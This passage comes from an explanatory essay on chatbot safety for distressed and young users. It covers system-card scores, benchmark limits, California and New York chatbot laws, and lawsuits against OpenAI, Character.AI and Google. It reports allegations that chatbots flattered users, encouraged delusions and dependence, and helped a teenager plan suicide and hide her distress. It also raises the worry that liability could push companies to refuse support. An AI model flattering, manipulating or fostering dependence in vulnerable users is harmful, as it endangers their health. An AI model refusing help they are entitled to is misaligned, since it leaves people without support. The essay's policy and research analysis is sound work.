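Instead of predicting ages, OpenAI could give everyone the teen protections until they proved they were adults. It already does something similar for people who use ChatGPT without an account, according to Nield. Doing this for account holders would mean asking an enormous number of adults for a selfie or an ID. Age prediction spares most of them that, but it requires OpenAI to infer every account holder's age from their behavior.

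In other respects, the system does fairly well by the standards in the previous section. Users can see their age category in their settings, OpenAI emails them when a new prediction moves them to the teen version, and they can reverse a mistake. Users would have none of these protections against a hidden label that marked them as probably unstable.

### Why safe replies can add up to an unsafe conversation

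A model that handles single messages well can still fail in a longer exchange. Anthropic tested both and reported how often each model responded appropriately:

| Model | Single messages with a clear risk | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% |

The longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. But we should expect some gap, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each reply independently has a 97.2% chance of being appropriate, the chance that all 20 replies in a conversation are appropriate is 0.972²⁰, or about 57%.

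In practice, the chances aren't independent, because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, so one bad reply makes another more likely.

The danger may also be visible only across several messages. Someone might ask how to find a new home for a dog, then how to close a bank account, then how to word a letter for a sister to open later. A filter that checks messages one at a time would let them all through because each question is ordinary. Together they could suggest that the person is planning suicide, though someone moving abroad might ask the same questions.

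OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on testing its new model, describes tests in which the intention to harm oneself or others typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on every set of these tests. It also ran them with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations.

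Combining them could help the person with the dog if the three questions came on different days. It also means the system carries signs of someone's distress from one conversation into the next. If the person was only moving abroad, a false alarm could affect how ChatGPT answers later questions.

Progress is hard to track from outside the company, as scores for newer Claude models show. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded appropriately in 94% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 8* attributes the improvement to updated graders, which checked, among other things, whether the model referred people to crisis help. If the grading changed between the two models, that may explain part of the 30-point gain.

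Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, which scored 86%, but the two scores come from different reports and the test may have changed in between, so they also don't establish that Claude got worse. An outsider could settle this by running all the models on the same conversations and scoring them the same way.

The matched conversations by Aquilina and colleagues are more useful for delusions because they test several companies' models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in the same way.

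### What the latest system cards report

Anthropic has reported setbacks as well as improvements. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it reported that the models had become worse in some respects at responding to people who discuss suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions that Claude receives on claude.ai. Companies that build companion apps on the same models write their own instructions, so their users may not benefit from the change.

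According to the July card, Claude Opus 5 performed about as well on user well-being as the previous version, Opus 4.8. However, Anthropic found that Opus 5's replies tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a dangerous habit safer for someone who isn't ready to stop. The extra detail could teach the person something harmful.

OpenAI reported its largest improvements in October 2025, when it updated GPT-5. It said that in difficult conversations, the share of replies that followed its policy on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6%, and the share that followed its policy on mental health rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. Failures therefore fell by about 95% and 90%. OpenAI separately estimated smaller improvements in ChatGPT, of about 80% for emotional reliance and 65% for mental health.

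Such tests can mislead because of how developers choose the questions. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it built its current benchmarks around cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well. If two equally good models each fail on 10% of questions, but mostly different ones, then on a test built from the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use, but readers may not realize that the tests could also exaggerate the improvement between models.

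Another reason is that OpenAI's tests, which are graded by language models, mainly check that replies contain nothing its policies forbid. The blogger thezvi objects in *GPT 5.5* that this doesn't measure whether a reply helps or harms the user. A reply that gave a grieving man a helpline number and ended the conversation could pass, even if it left him feeling dismissed.

OpenAI's tests for users under 18 cover six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all of them. But in October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

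Both results could be right, because OpenAI measured whether a new model followed its rules more often than an old one, while Common Sense Media judged whether the whole product was safe enough for teenagers. Common Sense Media also did some of its testing before the August launch, using paid accounts that it had registered to 13- and 17-year-olds.

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "high risk" in October 2025. The later change to "unacceptable" doesn't mean that the product became more dangerous, because the new assessment includes ChatGPT's mental health support, which had previously been rated separately as "unacceptable". Common Sense Media has supported bills to restrict AI companions, and OpenAI has a product to sell, so neither is a disinterested judge. Parents can't tell from the rating how often the chatbot fails. Common Sense Media would need to publish how many conversations it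 ran and how many went wrong.

### Harm that never becomes a crisis

Vecchione and colleagues (May 2026) argue that safety frameworks focus on acute danger in individual exchanges and largely miss harm that builds up over weeks. Participants who kept diaries recorded sessions of up to four hours. One woman felt that the chatbot encouraged her to go over every little situation when she could have moved on sooner. A man who cut back after using a chatbot for hours at a time noticed "a little bit of withdrawal". Such conversations can go on without any single reply breaking a rule. Someone may stop confiding in their friends months before they mention suicide and the chatbot shows a helpline.

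The study can't show how common this is, because it had only 18 participants, all volunteers. The researchers also acknowledge that they already considered the existing rules inadequate. However, a November 2025 test by Common Sense Media supports part of the criticism. It found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at suicide prevention but still failed teenagers with conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis.

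Developers can reply that they no longer look only for crises. OpenAI began testing for emotional reliance before the paper appeared, and its Astra card says that models should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. Anthropic's studies of sycophancy and disempowerment also covered harm well short of an emergency. The criticism is therefore too broad as a description of what developers measure.

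OpenAI's test measures whether a reply encourages dependence, but not whether a person becomes dependent. For example, a woman could ask ChatGPT every night for a year whether her husband still loves her. Each answer might be kind and sensible and pass the test, even if the habit kept her from asking him.

Vecchione and colleagues suggest building limits into chatbots, which could wind down long or repetitive conversations, respect stopping points that users set for themselves, and refer people to other help if they rely on the chatbot heavily during serious distress. Some participants had already written instructions telling their chatbots not to flatter them, but the researchers think it is unfair to expect people in distress to do this.

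The study didn't test these limits, and its findings are a reason to use them carefully. Many participants turned to chatbots because they had no good alternative, and one couldn't pay $200 for therapy. Winding down a conversation at midnight helps someone who then goes to sleep or calls a friend, but a user with nobody to call may just lie awake. A developer could test the limits by offering them to a random group of heavy users. After a few months, it could compare that group's contact with friends, sleep and mood to those of similar users who weren't offered the limits.

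### What would outsiders need to check?

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Whether these reports help will depend on what the company counts. OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the authorities about imminent threats of violence in the third quarter of 2026, according to El Destape's *OpenAI endurece los límites de ChatGPT*, but we can't judge that number without knowing how many of the threats were real and how many real threats OpenAI missed.

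Vecchione and colleagues want companies to disclose how often their systems raise false alarms, how often they miss someone who needs help, and how long they take to hand a person over to other help. They also want companies to report incidents to state attorneys general and record every change to a model. Outsiders would also need to know how many people have switched on parental alerts and Trusted Contact.

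False alarms are much easier to measure than missed cases, because reviewers can check a sample of the flagged conversations. In the earlier example of a crisis detector, the 28,415 conversations it didn't flag included those of 10 vulnerable people. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these conversations at random would probably find none of the 10, and would intrude on users' privacy. Developers could instead give independent researchers test accounts to play users whose condition is known, or ask volunteers who have been through a crisis to donate their chats.

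Researchers would need to test the product that people use. OpenAI ran its main tests of difficult conversations on Astra without ChatGPT's safeguards, and Anthropic largely fixed a problem with self-harm through claude.ai's instructions. Someone who tested only the underlying models could find a fault that the app corrects or miss one that the app introduces, such as asking another question whenever the user tries to leave.

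## What does the law require, and who is liable?

California and New York require some of the safeguards that developers present as their own policies, such as referring suicidal users to a helpline. In autumn 2026 both states added laws to protect children. But no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

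### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, which took effect in 2026, covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). It places duties on operators, the companies that offer such chatbots to people in California. If a companion app runs on another company's model, the app's company is an operator, but the model's developer may not be.

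An operator must tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled. It must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish the details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

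From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and which protocols they use, and the state will publish the data. The number of referrals won't show whether the protocols work, because it could rise with better detection or with more false alarms.

The definition probably covers general assistants as well as companion apps. It depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how a company markets it, and the exception for productivity tools applies only to bots that people use solely for that purpose. ChatGPT can meet people's social needs, as the protests over the removal of GPT-4o showed. Before the bill became law, the law firm Crowell & Moring argued in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the bill could cover AI assistants, and even a bank's chatbot that helps customers manage stress.

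### Stricter rules for children in California

A second law, SB 1119, replaces the rules for minors with much more detailed ones. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). OpenAI, which his parents have sued, supported the law.

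Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). By default, a chatbot must not remember a child's earlier conversations or send push notifications, though the memory rule is looser for those aged 16 and 17. Children can chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. California's limits are therefore strictest for children whose parents haven't linked an account, although those parents don't receive ChatGPT's alerts.

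Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, or using flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". A chatbot can still comfort a distressed 14-year-old, but the company will have to decide when comfort starts to encourage reliance.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with revenue under $500 million, which probably include the makers of many companion apps, don't need audits until 2032. The public will see only a summary of each audit.

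Under the law, an operator has to act if it "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The operator can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* overstates this duty by saying that companies must notify parents if young users show signs of emotional distress.

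California's SB 1119 may leave children with less protection for six months. It deletes the old duties towards users known to be minors, including reminders every three hours. It sets no later date for the deletion, so that would normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the new duties don't begin until July. Unless another law requires the reminders, operators could drop them in between.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over violations of most of the safety duties, though emotional harm counts only if it is serious.

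### New York's two laws

New York's older law, in effect since November 2025, covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" (The Indian Express, *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*). This definition fits Replika better than ChatGPT, but Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards For AI Companions Are Now In Effect* argues that the law also covers chatbots that act as companions without being designed to. Operators must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. They must also tell users, at the start and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

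The newer law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and protects under-18s. It clearly covers general assistants, because it applies to any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, with narrow exceptions for uses such as customer service. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a chatbot talking with a minor may not suggest that it has human emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship, present opinions as its own, flatter the user, or ask about the user's emotions more than their question requires. It also may not use health or personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

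Some of these bans are hard to apply. If a 15-year-old asks which of her two poems is better, an honest answer is an opinion, and praising the better one might count as flattery. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, quotes Justine Gluck of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups call the law unconstitutionally vague.

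The bill's original text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), was more precise about flattery and would have banned only flattery that a chatbot put ahead of the user's safety. It would also have let injured people sue. If a chatbot had encouraged someone to harm themselves and they then did so, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company showed otherwise. Under the final law, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation, according to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026).

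New York's ban on using older personal information could weaken OpenAI's safety context, a safeguard meant to combine warning signs from separate conversations. If a girl tells ChatGPT on Monday that she has been hurting herself, and on Wednesday asks for ideas for long-sleeved summer clothes, the ban could stop ChatGPT from using Monday's message in Wednesday's reply unless an exception applies. California's limit on memory has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe.

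| Law | Takes effect | Covers general assistants? | Protects | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 2026 | Probably | All users, with extra duties to known minors | People it injures |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly July 2027 | Probably | Under-18s | Prosecutors and harmed children |
| New York's older law | November 2025 | Perhaps, if they act as companions | All users | Attorney general |
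| New York's newer law | January 2027 | Yes | Under-18s | Attorney general |

### Federal and European rules

A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require chatbots to verify users' ages and make certain disclosures. A Senate committee has approved it for consideration by the full chamber (Bill Sponsor, *S. 3062*, 2025), but it isn't law.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies to both general assistants and companion apps. Developers must ensure that people are informed they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also prohibits AI that exploits someone's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that used a customer's poverty to talk him out of a refund might violate this ban if he lost enough money. But loneliness isn't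 on the list, and the ban doesn't require developers to look for vulnerable people or help them.

### The Garcia and Raine cases

Courts have decided very little about harm from chatbots, so most accounts of such harm are still allegations. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death. Garcia also testified in favour of SB 243, according to the Office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the bill.

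Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods that he used. In its November 2025 response to their lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing his death, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The Los Angeles Times still described his parents' claims as allegations when California named its law after him in September 2026.

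### The states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

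The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without good reason that ChatGPT was safe, particularly for children. They say it has assisted with suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to make them dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

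The states want court orders that change how ChatGPT behaves, as well as penalties, damages and the profits that OpenAI allegedly made from young users who came to harm, according to Geo News (2026). They also want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves, a demand that has little to do with companionship.

Four individuals or their representatives also filed suits in San Francisco on the same day as the states, with help from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, which had already helped file a dozen others. California's courts are handling many of these suits in one coordinated proceeding, which should make rulings more consistent, though each plaintiff's history differs.

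### The suit over Gemini

In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl, called Emma in the complaint, sued Google. According to Common Dreams, they allege that Gemini told her over several months that she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. They say that she found Gemini through a Google search, used it on a school laptop, and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March 2026. She didn't attempt suicide. Google replied that its search features, including those that use AI, connect people in crisis with support.

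The parents are also suing under SB 243, so a court could decide whether a general assistant is a companion chatbot. Emma's long exchanges would support their argument that Gemini can meet social needs. Google could argue that a search feature isn't designed to sustain a relationship, although the law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. Even if the law applies, the parents must show that Google violated it and that the violation injured Emma.

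### What do plaintiffs have to prove?

The rules vary by state, but an example shows how the main claims differ. Suppose the man who suspects his neighbour of spying spends a month talking to a chatbot that agrees with him. He stops sleeping, smashes the neighbour's windows and ends up in hospital.

If he claims defective design, he has to show that the chatbot was unreasonably dangerous and, in many states, that a safer design was practical. He could point to models that rarely supported delusions in tests by Aquilina and colleagues, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. If he claims failure to warn, he has to show that the company didn't tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about, and that a warning would have made a difference. The last point may be difficult to prove if he was too ill to believe a warning, though one might have alerted his family.

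A negligence claim focuses on whether the company took reasonable care. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI was careless to release its sycophantic GPT-4o update without testing specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI could reply that it began withdrawing the update within days.

The main claim in the state suits is deceptive marketing, which depends on what the company told the public. A state usually doesn't have to prove that the chatbot made a particular person ill, only that the company misled consumers. This is probably the states' strongest approach, because advertisements are much easier to interpret than a patient's medical history. But the states must still show that the company's safety claims were misleading, and a vague promise to take safety seriously may not be enough.

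The states also allege public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. This claim seems weaker because nuisance law developed to deal with problems such as polluted water and blocked roads, and courts disagree about extending it to products people choose to use.

Social media cases give plaintiffs some encouragement. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently harmed a child through addictive design features. That finding doesn't bind courts in chatbot cases, but it shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for how it designs a product.

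### Causation, free speech and misuse

To win damages for an injury, a plaintiff generally has to show that the product more likely than not contributed to it. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 people in some group would have a psychotic episode in a given year without chatbots, and that 3 in 1,000 have one if they use them heavily. The chatbot accounts for one of every three episodes among heavy users, so the chance that it caused any particular patient's episode is only about 33%. If it multiplies the risk by R, then:

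share of cases due to the chatbot = (R − 1) / R

The share exceeds half only if R is greater than 2. This formula assumes that the chatbot causes extra episodes and doesn't merely bring some forward or make others worse. A plaintiff can also use evidence about their own case, such as a log in which the chatbot told them to stop taking medication the day before they stopped. Without such evidence, no individual might be able to prove their case even if the chatbot caused an extra 1,000 episodes among a million heavy users. Suits by states could address such harm.

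Companies can also argue that a chatbot's words are speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. In Garcia's case, Conway said she wasn't prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that early stage. The settlement left the question open. Google, Meta and TikTok are using the First Amendment to challenge a separate California law on social media. They also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. That protection seems to fit chatbots less well, because the company's own model generates the replies.

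In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that the user misused ChatGPT. That argument is weaker if the company could have foreseen the misuse, and its published estimates show it knows that suicidal people use ChatGPT. The company has a better defence when a user deliberately defeats several safeguards than when a user simply keeps talking.

Even a successful plaintiff may not get much money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation report that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to the company's technology at $20 million. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits and makes people with claims share whatever the company has left. Meanwhile, another company may keep using the technology. Rules that prevent harm before release are therefore more useful than a right to sue a company that can't pay.

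### Should developers have a duty of care?

In *It's Time for Accountability*, policy analyst Allie Maloney calls on Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies. They would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test for those harms and publish the results. A duty of care can cover harms omitted from a list like New York's, but companies are less certain what it requires until courts have interpreted it.

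Maloney argues that such a law would likely have enabled OpenAI to catch the failures that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens. That is doubtful, since OpenAI already tests its models for several of these risks. The law would help more by letting outsiders see the test results and perhaps making OpenAI defend them in court.

One objection is privacy, because a company has to find out which users are children to treat them differently, so more people may have to show their faces or IDs. SB 1119 also requires operators to keep conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm for at least three years in some cases, such as after they notify a parent of an imminent threat. These records could help a family prove what happened, but a leak would be very damaging.

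Another objection is that people could lose access to support. If a company can be liable for what its chatbot says to a distressed teenager but not for refusing to talk to him, it has a reason to refuse. The Business Council, an industry group, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of New York's bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. The group has an interest in looser rules, but the concern is reasonable. A girl who can't ask her parents about coming out might lose her only source of advice. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring companies to consider the harm of withholding help as well as the harm of giving it.

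Maloney's proposal applies only to minors, so adults could still talk to a companion every evening. But rules for children can also restrict adults. Under SB 1119, an operator that doesn't want to check ages can apply the child settings to everyone, and it can't relax them for a user until it has actual knowledge that the user isn't a child. An adult who refused to prove his age could therefore be limited to two hours a day.

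### Does inferring vulnerability create a duty to act?

California's SB 243 and New York's older law require chatbots to refer users to help when they say they are suicidal. New York's law refers to suicidal thoughts "expressed by a user", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. Someone who asks about rehoming a dog, closing a bank account and writing a letter to their sister may be suicidal but hasn't said so. Neither law clearly requires the chatbot to refer them to help, even if its internal activations indicate that it has detected the risk.

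SB 1119 comes closer to creating such a duty. It requires an operator to act once the operator "determines" that a child is in imminent danger. It doesn't say that the child must have expressed suicidal thoughts, so an inference from ordinary questions could count. But the law doesn't clearly require the operator to make a determination, so a company might avoid the duty by not looking very hard for signs of danger.

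In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient is dangerous. A therapist who avoids asking about the danger can therefore still be liable.

Courts may be reluctant to apply that rule to chatbots, because developers have hundreds of millions of users and no agreed professional standard for judging who is in danger. It would be unfair to hold that a developer should have known from activations that a man was paranoid, since nobody can yet read a user model reliably. It would be more reasonable to expect a developer to notice weeks of messages about persecution. None of the suits against Character.AI, OpenAI and Google described here has settled whether an inference alone creates a duty.

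If a court recognizes such a duty, a modest response, such as mentioning a helpline, should usually satisfy it, because most flags for rare conditions are wrong. The case for liability is stronger when a company uses an inference for its own benefit. A company that uses a customer's loneliness to choose when to offer him a subscription can hardly claim not to know that he is lonely. SB 1119 bars operators from using personal information from children's chats to target advertising at them, but California's chatbot laws don't give adults the same protection.
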